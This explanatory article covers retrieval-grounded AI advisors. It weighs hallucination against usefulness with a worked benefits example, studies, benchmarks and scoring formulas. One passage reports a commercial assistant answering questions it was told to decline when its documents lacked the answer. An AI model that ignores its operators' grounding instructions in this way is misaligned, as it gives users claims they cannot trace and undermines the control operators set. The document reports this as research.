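# Hallucination and usefulness in AI advisors that answer from several retrieved sources

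## How a retrieval-grounded advisor works and where the trade-off arises

A retrieval-grounded advisor is a language model that searches a document collection and answers a user's question from the passages it finds. Law firms, hospitals, government departments and customer-support desks use them because a language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which may be wrong, out of date, or missing the organisation's own rules. Patrick Lewis and colleagues gave the technique its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in 2020.

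Developers ground advisors in retrieved passages largely to reduce hallucination. Here, a hallucination is a claim that the retrieved passages do not support or that they contradict, and a claim is one factual statement that a reader can check by itself. Many developers also instruct the model to use only the passages. That should suppress invention, but it may also lead the advisor to decline questions it could have answered, repeat a document's mistake, or miss a conclusion that follows only from several documents together.

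An invented case shows the difficulty. A carer writes to a public-service advisor: "I earn £210 a week, pay £30 a week into a pension and look after my father for 40 hours a week. Can I get carer's allowance?" Three documents bear on the question:

- Source A limits a claimant's weekly earnings to £200 after deductions.
- Source B lists half of pension contributions as a deduction.
- Source C requires at least 35 hours of care a week.

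If no other conditions or deductions apply, the answer is yes. Half of £30 is £15, and £210 − £15 = £195, which is under the limit; 40 hours is more than 35. No source states this answer, but the sources and the carer's own figures entail it, so if they are all true, the answer must be true too. Building an answer from several sources, none of which contains all of it, is called synthesis. The real British rules are similar. The government's page *Carer's Allowance* gives the limit as £204 a week after tax, National Insurance and expenses, and counts half of pension contributions as an expense.

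### One question through the pipeline

Before anyone asks a question, developers split the documents into passages, often a few hundred words each, and build a searchable index of them. The British government's chatbot for official guidance, GOV.UK Chat, uses such an index. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, reports that the index held about 100,000 web pages, split by heading into roughly 700,000 passages. DSIT has since launched the chatbot across the GOV.UK app and hopes to relieve call centres. It estimates in Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the tool could handle up to half of their queries. Splitting can separate rules that the carer needs together. If one page gives the earnings limit under one heading and the deductions under another, the two rules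 end up in separate passages, and a search can find one without the other.

When the question arrives, the search engine scores the passages against it. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, set out the two standard methods. Keyword search usually relies on a formula called BM25, which adds up a score for every question word *t* that occurs in a passage *d*:

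score = Σ IDF(t) × f(t,d) × (k + 1) / [f(t,d) + k × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl)]

Here f(t,d) counts how often the word occurs, IDF(t) gives rare words more weight, |d| / avgdl compares the passage's length with the average, and k and b are settings. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. With k at 1.2 and a passage of average length, ten occurrences score 1.96 times as much as one. Embedding search matches texts by meaning. A neural network turns the question and each passage into separate lists of numbers, and the score is the dot product of the two lists. The network is trained to give related texts similar lists. GOV.UK Chat uses embeddings, which work better when people do not phrase their questions in official language.

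Neither score measures whether the passages together settle the question. Sources A and C both mention carer's allowance and will rank high. Source B might be on a general page about how departments count earnings that doesn't mention carers. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, identify this as a basic weakness of searching once, because a single search misses the connecting document when the documents needed together don't resemble each other. In the "agentic" systems they survey, the model can search again after reading the first results. Here, it could search for what counts as a deduction.

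A ranking step then reorders the candidates, and the system keeps the top few. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes weighting passages by document type so that current, relevant guidance ranks higher. The system adds the selected passages to the prompt with the question and instructions, and the model writes its answer. The last step is checking. GOV.UK Chat uses another language model to screen each draft for unwanted advice, tone and quality, and gives the user links to the source pages. Other systems use a verifier, a model that checks whether given passages support a claim.

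### Why retrieved text reduces invention, and why some remains

Without documents, a model has to produce every fact from its parameters, the numbers set by training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model cannot infer from patterns. After initial training, the model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. An obscure rule about pension deductions is similarly hard to infer from patterns. With source B in the prompt, the model can read the rule instead of recalling it.

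Early evidence that retrieval reduces hallucination came from conversation models. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) compared the model BART-Large with versions of it that retrieved passages from Wikipedia. Annotators found false content in 68.2% of the plain model's replies and in 7.9% to 21.5% of the replies written with retrieval, depending on the design. They counted factual errors whether or not a retrieved passage supported them. Because they worked from samples of 100 replies, small differences between designs could be due to chance, but the fall from 68% is far too large for that.

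In the same experiment, annotators called 85.5% of the plain model's replies engaging, compared with 71.2% to 85.0% for models with retrieval. Shuster and colleagues attributed the drop to some models relying too heavily on the retrieved text. Increasing the number of documents from five to 25 also raised the best design's rate of false content from 7.9% to 19.8%. More text may be harder to combine, but the extra documents were presumably also less relevant, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

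Recent systems show the same benefit more clearly. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial retrieval products and a model without retrieval on 1,000 short factual questions. About 56% of answers were wrong without retrieval, compared with 2% to 3% with it. The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three products, though theirs came last of the three on their own headline score. The test was also easy for retrieval systems because the collection held one document per question, that document contained the answer for 982 of the questions, and no question required combining documents.

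Much more hallucination remains after retrieval when the material is harder. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. It required citations outside the coding tasks and checked whether each cited source existed and supported the claim. Web search cut the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, from 60.0% to 30.2%. On research questions, search reduced faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of claims still lacked support in the source they cited. That last figure was 51.6% for GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model of the same period, in its thinking mode. A real reference that doesn't support its claim is arguably worse for a reader than an invented one, because quickly checking that the source exists won't reveal the error.

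Some of the remainder comes from questions that the documents cannot answer. For *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) generated documents from a database of made-up facts and included questions about people and details that appeared nowhere in them. The best of 35 open-weight models invented an answer to 1.19% of these questions when the documents ran to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At 200,000 tokens, every model tested exceeded 10%. Even models that were good at finding facts could make them up. Qwen3 235B answered about 89% of all questions correctly but fabricated answers to more than a fifth of the unanswerable ones. Kalai and colleagues offer a reason why models guess. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score, even when a search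 finds nothing.

Retrieved passages can also make answers worse. In *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026), a model wrote chest X-ray reports with the help of earlier reports. Relevant reports doubled its clinical F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed findings against false ones, from 0.201 without retrieval to 0.402. Clinically mismatched reports cut it to 0.043 because the model copied findings from them almost without exception. An experiment in *From Architecture to Output* (2026) suggests a cause. It compared models that have attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier text to produce each new word, with matched models that lack it. The models without attention failed at recall just as often but adopted misleading text from the prompt less. Attention seems to carry text from the prompt into the answer whether or not the text is right.

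### Four ways for an answer to be good

The X-ray model was loyal to its sources and wrong about the patient, so one word such as "accuracy" will not do. Faithfulness is the degree to which the retrieved passages, taken together, support an answer's claims. Factual correctness is agreement with the world, whatever the passages contain. Completeness is the share of the points a good answer needs that the answer contains. The carer's question pulls these apart:

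| Answer | Passages shown to the model | Faithful | Correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. After a £15 pension deduction your earnings are £195, and you give enough care." | A, B, C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same answer, with the pension rule recalled from training | A, C | No | Yes | Yes |
| "No. Your earnings after deductions are £195 and the limit is £190." | An outdated A with a £190 limit, B, C | Yes | No | No |
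| "You must give at least 35 hours of care a week." | A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No |
| "No. The limit is £200 and you earn £210." | A, C | Only in part | No | No |

The error in the last row is easy to miss because checking each statement by itself reveals nothing false. Source A does set a limit of £200, and the carer does earn £210. But the verdict is unsupported, because the limit applies after deductions and neither A nor C lists them. From these two passages alone, a faithful advisor could say only that the result depends on the deductions.

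Usefulness is how well an answer serves the user's question. It has no single measure; researchers use correctness, completeness or users' ratings, and these can give conflicting results. The Government Digital Service sensibly scores groundedness, factual accuracy, completeness and answer rate separately, but it checks accuracy against GOV.UK, so an answer that repeats an error in official guidance would pass. This is a current risk for Carer's Allowance. According to Citizens Advice's *Carer's Allowance*, the Department for Work and Pensions is reviewing overpayments from 2015 to 2025 because an investigation found its guidance on earnings unclear. An advisor that reproduced that guidance faithfully would have confused users in the same way.

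Correct answers that the retrieved documents don't support are common too. Do Rosario and colleagues asked 18 questions three times each, all with answers missing from the document collection. Google's Gemini product answered 53 of the 54 times and was right in 33 of them, although its instructions were to use only the documents and decline otherwise. Those 33 answers would pass a test of correctness but fail a test of faithfulness to the documents.

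### Strict and permissive grounding

Under strict grounding, the model may use only the retrieved passages and must refuse if they do not support an answer. Permissive grounding lets the model combine the passages with its own knowledge. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) uses typical prompts for both. Its strict prompt restricts the model to the evidence and requires the reply "NO_ANSWER" if the evidence does not clearly support an answer. Its permissive prompt allows both the evidence and general knowledge. Real systems fall at many points between quoting the passages and composing freely. GOV.UK Chat's designers ask the model to ignore its training data, as in strict grounding, but have it offer a partial answer instead of refusing when GOV.UK lacks a complete one.

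The drawback of strict grounding rules is easiest to see when retrieval fails. *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that such rules may lower coverage, the share of questions a system answers, when the search misses or an automatic check misjudges whether a source supports a claim. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports results for the extreme case, in which the prompt contains no facts. Six models scored an F1 of 0.035 under a strict instruction and 0.299 under a permissive one. Because the models were following instructions, the gap shows how much of their own knowledge the strict instruction kept them from using. It does not show how strictness affects performance when the right passages are present.

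The carer's question suggests that it can have a drawback even then. With A, B and C all in the prompt, "use only the evidence" doesn't specify whether the model may subtract £15 from £210. If the rule allows controlled inference, the model can subtract and answer yes. Controlled inference means drawing conclusions that the sources together entail but no source states, and adding nothing else. If the model takes the rule to mean that it may state only what a single passage states, it can list the three conditions or refuse to answer. It can also compare £210 with £200 and answer no, which contradicts the passages taken together.

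Most of the evidence so far compares retrieval with no retrieval, which leaves the effect of the strict rule itself largely open. The case for a trade-off consists of three claims, and each could be true without the others:

1. Strict grounding reduces fabrication. With the same passages, a model under a strict rule makes fewer unsupported claims than under a permissive one.
2. Strict grounding reduces usefulness. The advisor refuses questions it could have answered, or gives answers that are less correct, less complete or less welcome to users.
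3. Strict grounding can reduce faithfulness itself when sources must be combined. A model that keeps to single statements may reach a verdict that the passages, read together, rule out.

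## From quotation to free composition: how far an answer may depart from its sources

A model told to use only the retrieved passages could copy them, reword them, or use them to reach a conclusion that none of them contains. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) divides this range into five levels, from search engines that list extracts from web pages to chatbots that compose freely.

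Their definitions compare each sentence of an answer, u, with Q, the set of source quotes it cites. Q ⇒ u means that the quotes entail the sentence. Q ⇔ u means that the sentence also entails the quotes, so they convey the same information. The table applies each level to the carer's question and treats the carer's figures as premises alongside the quotes.

| Level | In words | In symbols | Answer to the carer |
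|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Each unit is one extract from a source | u = q, where q is the only quote in Q | Three search results, showing the parts of A, B and C that contain the rules |
| Quoted | Word-for-word quotes, with a few linking words | Q ⇔ u, and u contains every quote in Q | "Earnings must be £200 a week or less after deductions" (A), and "half of pension contributions" count as a deduction (B). Carers must give "at least 35 hours of care a week" (C). |
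| Paraphrased | The same information in new words | Q ⇔ u | You can earn up to £200 a week once deductions come off (A). Half of what you pay into a pension comes off (B). You need to provide 35 hours of care or more (C). |
| Entailed | Nothing beyond what follows from the quotes | Q ⇒ u | Yes. You earn £195 after deductions, which is under the limit, and you give enough care (A, B, C). |
| Abstractive | Cited claims follow from the quotes; other claims need no source | Q ⇒ the cited claims in u | Yes. You earn £195 after deductions and give enough care (A, B, C). You will also get National Insurance credits. |

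Only the entailed and abstractive answers give the carer the result. "You qualify" follows from the rules and the carer's figures, but it does not imply a £200 limit, so the double arrow fails. The symbols alone would still allow a paraphrase to repeat every rule and figure and then add "so you qualify", because an entailed conclusion adds no logical content and the sentence would be logically equivalent to its premises. The verbal definition excludes this sentence by barring a paraphrase from adding claims or shortening the reasoning.

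Most research systems aim for the entailed level. Few quote their sources; the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found direct quotes in only one type of task. In *SEMQA*, which is close to the quoted level, models are to join word-for-word extracts from several sources with short linking phrases.

### What readers gain and lose at each level

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gave early evidence that answers with more accurate citations can be less helpful. The study put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines of early 2023 that wrote answers with citations. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest helpfulness ratings, while YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest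 ratings. The correlation between citation accuracy and helpfulness was −0.96, but it rests on four averages, and the helpfulness ratings ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62 out of 5. The suggested cause is more persuasive than the correlation. Bing Chat often copied its sources closely, which made its citations accurate even when the text was irrelevant. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

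Worledge and colleagues tested the levels more directly by building all five from the same quotes. GPT-4 wrote a quoted answer from the retrieved passages and then revised it into paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions. The extractive system listed the passages. The study also tested two other systems, for a total of seven: GPT-4 answering from memory, with Google's Vertex service finding citations afterwards, and Google's Gemini as it was in August and September 2024. The 480 queries were ordinary Google searches, searches that asked for an explanation suited to a third-grader, multi-step questions that combined facts from Wikipedia, and medical questions.

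Thirty-one crowd workers rated each answer's fluency and perceived utility from 1 to 3. They also judged whether each citation supported some part of its sentence and whether the citations together supported all of it. The researchers timed this last check. Perceived utility covered relevance, concision and style but not truth, which the workers often could not judge.

Perceived utility rose by as much as 200% from the extractive to the abstractive end. The share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and readers took up to three times as long to check a sentence as they did with quotations. The 200% should not be taken literally, because it is the largest rise that a scale from 1 to 3 allows and so presumably reflects rescaled ratings. The order of the levels is more informative.

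Inference also explains less of the fall in citation quality than the headline result suggests. In the study, citations fully supported about 90% of sentences in quoted answers, 89% in paraphrased, 85% in entailed and 76% in abstractive ones. Moving from quotation to entailment lowered the share by about five percentage points. The share was far lower for GPT-4 plus Vertex, at 43%, and Gemini, at 15%. Vertex finds citations after the answer is written, as Gemini sometimes does. Entailed answers did take longer to check than quoted ones, but paraphrasing alone added over 40% to the checking time.

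On the multi-step questions, perceived utility was no higher for paraphrased answers than for quoted ones, and rose only for entailed answers. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted and paraphrased answers described an Argentine director and a British one without saying whether the countries matched, while the entailed answer began with "No". Of the 40 quoted answers the researchers examined that had missed the top rating on such questions, 52.5% gave the premises without the conclusion.

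A system that draws conclusions from its sources can also draw the wrong ones. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* records an answer, meant to follow logically from its sources, that began "Yes" but then explained that two places were not in the same country. Gemini named a director born in 1956 as older than one born in 1937. A system that only quotes cannot make these mistakes, though it can mislead in other ways, as when one quoted answer presented a multiple-choice test option as a fact.

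Medical answers improved at the same level for a different reason. Of the 25 quoted medical answers that missed the top rating, 80% were too long and only 8% lacked a conclusion. The quoted answer to a question about how often to check blood sugar contained nine quotes, including instructions for pricking a finger. The entailed version had four sentences, but it omitted that a patient may have to check throughout the day. The condition Q ⇒ u allows any omission that leaves the remaining sentences true, so a shorter answer can be faithful but less complete.

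For high-stakes tasks, Worledge and colleagues recommend extracts or quotes when the text is usable as it stands, as in helping lawyers find documents. When the text must be rewritten, as in simplifying medical records, they recommend paraphrased or entailed answers. The carer's question is in the second group, and only an entailed answer resolves it.

### Whether readers check

These results are from 2024, and today's models reason much better than GPT-4 did, so errors like the one about the two directors' ages should be rarer. The extra checking time is more likely to persist because it depends on the reader. Later human studies suggest many readers barely check at all.

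The largest study is *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which users put their own questions to two anonymous search-based models and cast 12,652 votes for the better answer. The researchers estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. Irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient (0.273) as citations that supported their claims (0.285). The data are correlational, and a language model judged which citations were relevant, in a sample of about 800 conversations. Language models can be too lenient in such judgments. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers agreed with a model 69% of the time on whether sources fully supported a claim, and in 85% of the disagreements the model had accepted a claim that the researchers had not.

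Direct observation also suggests that users seldom check references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students' rates of hovering over or clicking references stayed below 25% for every system, yet their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. People describe themselves as more careful. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a model tells them. Even when people do check an answer, they can miss errors. When *HoT* (2025) highlighted the supporting facts in answers, people checked the answers nearly 25% faster but recognized only about 55% of the wrong ones as wrong.

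Quotation makes checking easier only if the quotes are real. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 26 creative professionals an assistant that answered with quotes from 162 documents. In one version, software compared each quote with its source and underlined it in green, yellow or red. The software marked 84 of 1,340 quotes as doubtful. The researchers confirmed that 79 of these were wrong, including 37 that the model had made up.

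The colours raised the average number of times a participant hovered over a citation from 3.5 to 21.4. Part of this increase occurred because the underlines gave people more to hover over. The number of source documents they opened rose only from 1.8 to 2.6, which could be chance. Participants also disliked some effects of staying close to the text. One described the quotes as "a big wall of text", and another wanted partial answers instead of "hard stops" when the documents didn't contain a full answer.

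### What controlled inference allows

Controlled inference is the part of the entailed level that goes beyond restating. To define it exactly, let P be the retrieved passages taken together and F the facts the user has given about their own case. A claim c is a controlled inference if two conditions hold:

- P and F together entail c, with no help except the rules of language, logic and arithmetic.
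- No passage in P states c by itself.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) draws nearly the same line for summaries of a single document. A summary sentence is explicitly supported if the document entails it and contains an equivalent of everything in the sentence. It is implicitly supported if the document entails it without containing such an equivalent. For example, one article reported that an athletics championship was awarded without bidding and that an earlier one "was also awarded without a bidding process". The summary's remark that this was not the first time is implicitly supported. A sentence is out-dependent if it follows only from the document combined with outside knowledge. It is fabricated if it does not contradict the document but does not follow from it even with outside knowledge. Controlled inference includes implicitly supported sentences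 and excludes out-dependent ones.

**Arithmetic** passes the test because a correct calculation, such as £210 − £15 = £195, adds no fact about the world. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), which tests long analytical answers about cryptocurrency, uses a similar rule. Its graders accept a cited claim if it can be derived from the sources, including by calculation or by combining several of them.

**Unit conversion** is acceptable when the rate is fixed by definition, but converting a rounded figure can add false precision. A web page that Worledge and colleagues use as an example gives the diameter of Jupiter's moon Ganymede as 3,270 miles, or 5,268 km. A model given only the figure in miles would calculate 5,263 km, because 3,270 is rounded. The figure in miles supports only "about 5,260 km". Converting pounds into euros is acceptable only if a passage gives the exchange rate, because the rate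 changes.

A claim fails if it depends on common knowledge that the source doesn't state, however familiar that knowledge is. One of Ding and colleagues' documents reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won a sixth green jacket. A summary turned this into six wins at the Masters Tournament, which is true but follows only if the reader knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket.

Knowledge of the world can't always be sharply separated from knowledge of the language. Tay (2025), in *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?*, told Google's NotebookLM that Lee Kuan Yew became prime minister on 1 January 1959 and asked whether he was born after 2 January 1959. NotebookLM failed to answer no. The inference should count as controlled, because anyone who understands what it means to take office knows that the person must already have been born.

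**A general rule applied to a person** passes if the user has supplied the facts the rule needs. But official rules mostly set requirements, which make a "no" easier to support than a "yes". If a carer gives 20 hours of care a week, source C alone shows that they do not qualify. Someone who meets every requirement in the retrieved passages may still not qualify, because the passages may leave out other requirements. The "yes" to our carer assumed that none were missing. Without a passage to confirm this, the advisor can conclude only that the carer meets the hours condition and, after the pension deduction, the earnings condition.

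**A likely but uncertain conclusion** fails. If the document gives only the year 1959, Lee was almost certainly born before then, but the text does not entail this. Weaker guesses can look just as natural. Tay asked several research assistants about a paper that measured gender-related concepts in academic texts. Most concluded that a search method would favour papers by male authors, although the paper had not looked at who the authors were. Adding "probably" doesn't fix such a claim, because a claim about likelihood needs its own support in the passages.

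**Advice that adds a value judgement** also fails. Suppose a carer earns £210 and pays nothing into a pension. Sources A and B entail that paying in £20 a week would bring countable earnings down to the £200 limit. They do not entail that the carer should do this, because that depends on how the carer weighs money now against money in retirement. The advisor can report a recommendation from a passage, or explain how to reach a goal the user has named.

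### Is a true but unstated fact a hallucination?

Controlled inference excludes common knowledge, but an answer may still include it. In a simple example from Tay, the retrieved text gives the Eiffel Tower's height and completion date but not its location, and the answer places it in Paris. Researchers disagree about whether this is a hallucination.

RAGTruth, a collection of answers labelled for errors, counts a claim missing from the source as a hallucination even if it may be true. Tay reports that RAGTruth's annotators marked the claim that a restaurant takes credit cards as a hallucination if the source did not mention cards, though they also tagged such claims as possibly true. *FaithBench* (2024) goes further and counts even a true claim as a hallucination if it contradicts the source. For example, if a passage states that water has a smell, an answer that water is odourless is a hallucination.

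The best argument for this strict view is that nobody can decide in advance what counts as common knowledge. Liu and colleagues expected a source even for "The Pope is Catholic", because a statement that seems obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another and may be wrong. In medicine or benefits law, most users don't know what specialists take for granted. True and false statements that a model makes from memory also read alike, so a user can't tell whether an uncited one is true.

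A correct answer also does not guarantee that the text around it is supported. In *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, Stolfo (2024) found that even for the largest model tested, about 25% of the outputs containing a correct answer were supported neither by the retrieved documents nor by the training documents searched. But the check used only one document at a time, so it could also have rejected a sound conclusion drawn from two.

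The opposing view is that an advisor should be allowed some background knowledge, because no document spells out everything its readers need. An advisor that refused all such knowledge would miss the obvious, as NotebookLM did about the prime minister's birth. *HalluLens* (2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter. By that definition, a fact correctly recalled from training is not a hallucination. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for answers about images, accepts an inference that RAGTruth's rule would reject. Its annotators accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, but they mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the beach could be anywhere. The practical argument for leniency is that if a hallucination count treats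 "Paris" the same as an invented pension rule, a developer can learn little from it about how much harm the errors could do.

The hallucination rate depends considerably on which sentences count as hallucinations. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by several models and found that 61% were explicitly supported, 13% implicitly supported and 9% out-dependent, while about 15% were fabricated or contradicted the document. Including the out-dependent sentences would raise the overall rate from 15% to 24%. For GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, the rate was 6%, but another 16% of its sentences were out-dependent or ambiguous, and counting those too would raise its rate to 22%.

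For an advisor whose users rely on its documents, the strict count is safer, as long as evaluators report true additions separately from false ones. Ding and colleagues' annotators had to make this distinction, because they could label a sentence out-dependent only after finding a reliable web page that supported it. A running advisor can also check for support before adding a claim. If it searches for a passage on National Insurance credits before mentioning them to the carer, it can either support the remark or leave it out.

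## Measuring faithfulness and usefulness together

Once evaluators have decided what counts as a hallucination, they can label each claim in an answer. To compare two advisors, they must also combine the labels into a score and consider it alongside a score for usefulness. Several common ways of doing this can rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

### From claims to scores

Claim-level scoring measures an answer's faithfulness as the share of its claims that the retrieved passages support. An evaluator, usually a language model, splits the answer into claims, and a verifier checks each claim against the passages.

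Suppose the advisor tells the carer: "Yes. £15 of your pension contribution comes off, which brings your earnings under the limit, and you give enough care." This answer contains four claims: £15 comes off, the remaining earnings are under the limit, the care is enough, and the carer qualifies. Sources A, B and C and the carer's own figures entail all four, so faithfulness is 4/4.

For a set of N answers, let answer i contain nᵢ claims, of which the passages support sᵢ. Then:

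- Faithfulness of answer i = sᵢ / nᵢ
- Claim-level hallucination rate = Σ(nᵢ − sᵢ) / Σnᵢ
- Answer-level hallucination rate = number of answers with sᵢ < nᵢ, divided by N
- Completeness of answer i = required points the answer states / all required points

Completeness needs an extra step, because someone has to list the required points before scoring begins.

Splitting the answer more or less finely changes n, and therefore the rates, but seems to have little effect on the verifier's performance. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on whole claims and on the same claims broken into smaller facts, accepting a claim only if all its parts passed. The average scores of ten verifiers changed by at most 0.6 points out of 100.

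Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany, and citation recall is the share of sentences whose citations support them. Liu and colleagues used both measures in their 2023 study of search engines.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) uses versions of precision and recall that give partial credit. A citation scores 1 if the passage fully supports the sentence, 0.5 if it partly supports it and 0 if it doesn't support it. Precision divides the total score by the number of citations, and recall divides it by the number of sentences. In the paper's example, one passage partly supports the first sentence of a three-sentence answer, another fully supports the second, and the third sentence has no citation. Precision is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 and recall is (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5.

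### Short answers against long ones

Suppose a good answer needs five points. A short answer makes three claims, all supported, and covers two of the points. A long one makes ten claims, nine of them supported, and covers all five.

| Measure | Short answer | Long answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 3/3 = 100% | 9/10 = 90% | Short |
| Free of hallucination | Yes | No | Short |
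| Completeness | 2/5 = 40% | 5/5 = 100% | Long |
| Harmonic mean of faithfulness and completeness | 57% | 95% | Long |

The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab / (a + b), which is low if either value is low. Using it involves an implicit judgement about how much harm an unsupported claim does. A developer can make that judgement explicit by adding 1 for each required point covered and subtracting a penalty λ for each unsupported claim. The short answer then scores 2 and the long one 5 − λ, so the short answer scores higher only if λ is greater than 3. A penalty that large may be right for a drug dose but too high for a list of museum opening times.

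Length also directly raises the answer-level error rate. If each claim has a probability e of being unsupported and errors are independent, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 2%, this is 11% for six claims and 30% for 18. A strict instruction that only made answers shorter would therefore lower the answer-level rate without making each claim more reliable. If errors cluster, as when a model misreads one rule and gets several claims wrong, the rate for 18 claims would be lower than 30%.

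### A high faithfulness score with no passages

An advisor can even score well on faithfulness when it has nothing to be faithful to. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of finding passages for 250 biomedical questions. The collection held 40,181 passages from PubMed, a database of medical research. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote every answer from ten retrieved passages, under the same strict prompt. It also served as the judge for the evaluation program DeepEval.

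Apart from plain embedding search, the strategies were:

- **Keyword and embedding search combined**.
- **Reranking**, in which a second model reads the question together with each of 30 candidates and keeps the best ten.
- **Rephrasing**, in which GPT-4o-mini writes three other versions of the question and the system merges the results.
- **Diversity**, which avoids passages that resemble those already chosen.

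In the results, "relevant passages" measures how much of the retrieved material related to the question, and "needed evidence" measures how much of the information needed the search found. The study measures usefulness by answer relevancy, which is how directly an answer addresses the question, whether or not the answer is true.

| Strategy | Relevant passages | Needed evidence | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
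|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.695 |
| Keyword and embedding | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.696 |
| Reranking | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.701 |
| Rephrasing | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.897 | 0.680 |
| Diversity | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.893 | 0.658 |
| No passages | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The model scored highest on faithfulness when it had no retrieved passages. Bal and Puhan explain that DeepEval treats a claim as faithful unless it contradicts the passages, and without passages there is nothing to contradict. If DeepEval required the passages to support each claim, every claim in those answers would have failed. The answers' low relevancy score shows that they were of little use, so Bal and Puhan advise against interpreting the faithfulness score on its own.

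The same flaw weakens the other faithfulness scores. They stayed between 0.893 and 0.902, with overlapping confidence intervals, even though retrieval quality varied considerably. Bal and Puhan credit the prompt, which told the model to use only the documents and to report when the evidence was insufficient. The prompt may be the reason, but the study didn't test a permissive prompt for comparison. DeepEval would also have passed any invented claim on a subject that the passages didn't mention.

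It is also unclear how much synthesis the questions required. The study reports that 99.2% of them needed several passages, but it counts a question as needing synthesis if no single passage contains the answer word for word. That would include questions whose answers paraphrase a single passage.

### Benchmarks that score both sides

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, rejects answers that are faithful but uninformative. Each task gives a model one document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only that document. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey, lists 860 public tasks and 859 private ones. Judge models first reject responses that do not adequately address the request, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" when the user asked for the reasons. They then check that every factual claim in the remaining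 responses is grounded in the prompt.

Under this rule, the long answer in the earlier example fails because of its one unsupported claim. The short answer passes only if the judges think two of the five points are enough.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reports results for the second version of the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average across the whole FACTS suite, which also tests recall, search and images, but it scored lower on grounding than its predecessor. The survey gives an early top score of 83.6% for the first version, but that version used different judge models, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

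A score near 70% could result from a 2% error rate per claim if responses averaged 18 independent claims, so it does not mean that 30% of claims were ungrounded.

The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 responses. Both judges had a macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores on grounded and ungrounded responses, of about 65 out of 100. The published rates imply that GPT-5 correctly rejected 46 of the 68 ungrounded responses but wrongly rejected 69 of the 252 grounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected 33 and wrongly rejected 42. Averaged across the two judges, the grounding score for this sample would have been 70%, while the human raters passed 79%. The leaderboard may therefore understate how often models are grounded by human standards.

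FACTS Grounding reveals little about synthesis across sources. Each prompt contains one document or set of reviews, and the prompt writers had instructions to avoid tasks that required mathematical or logical reasoning.

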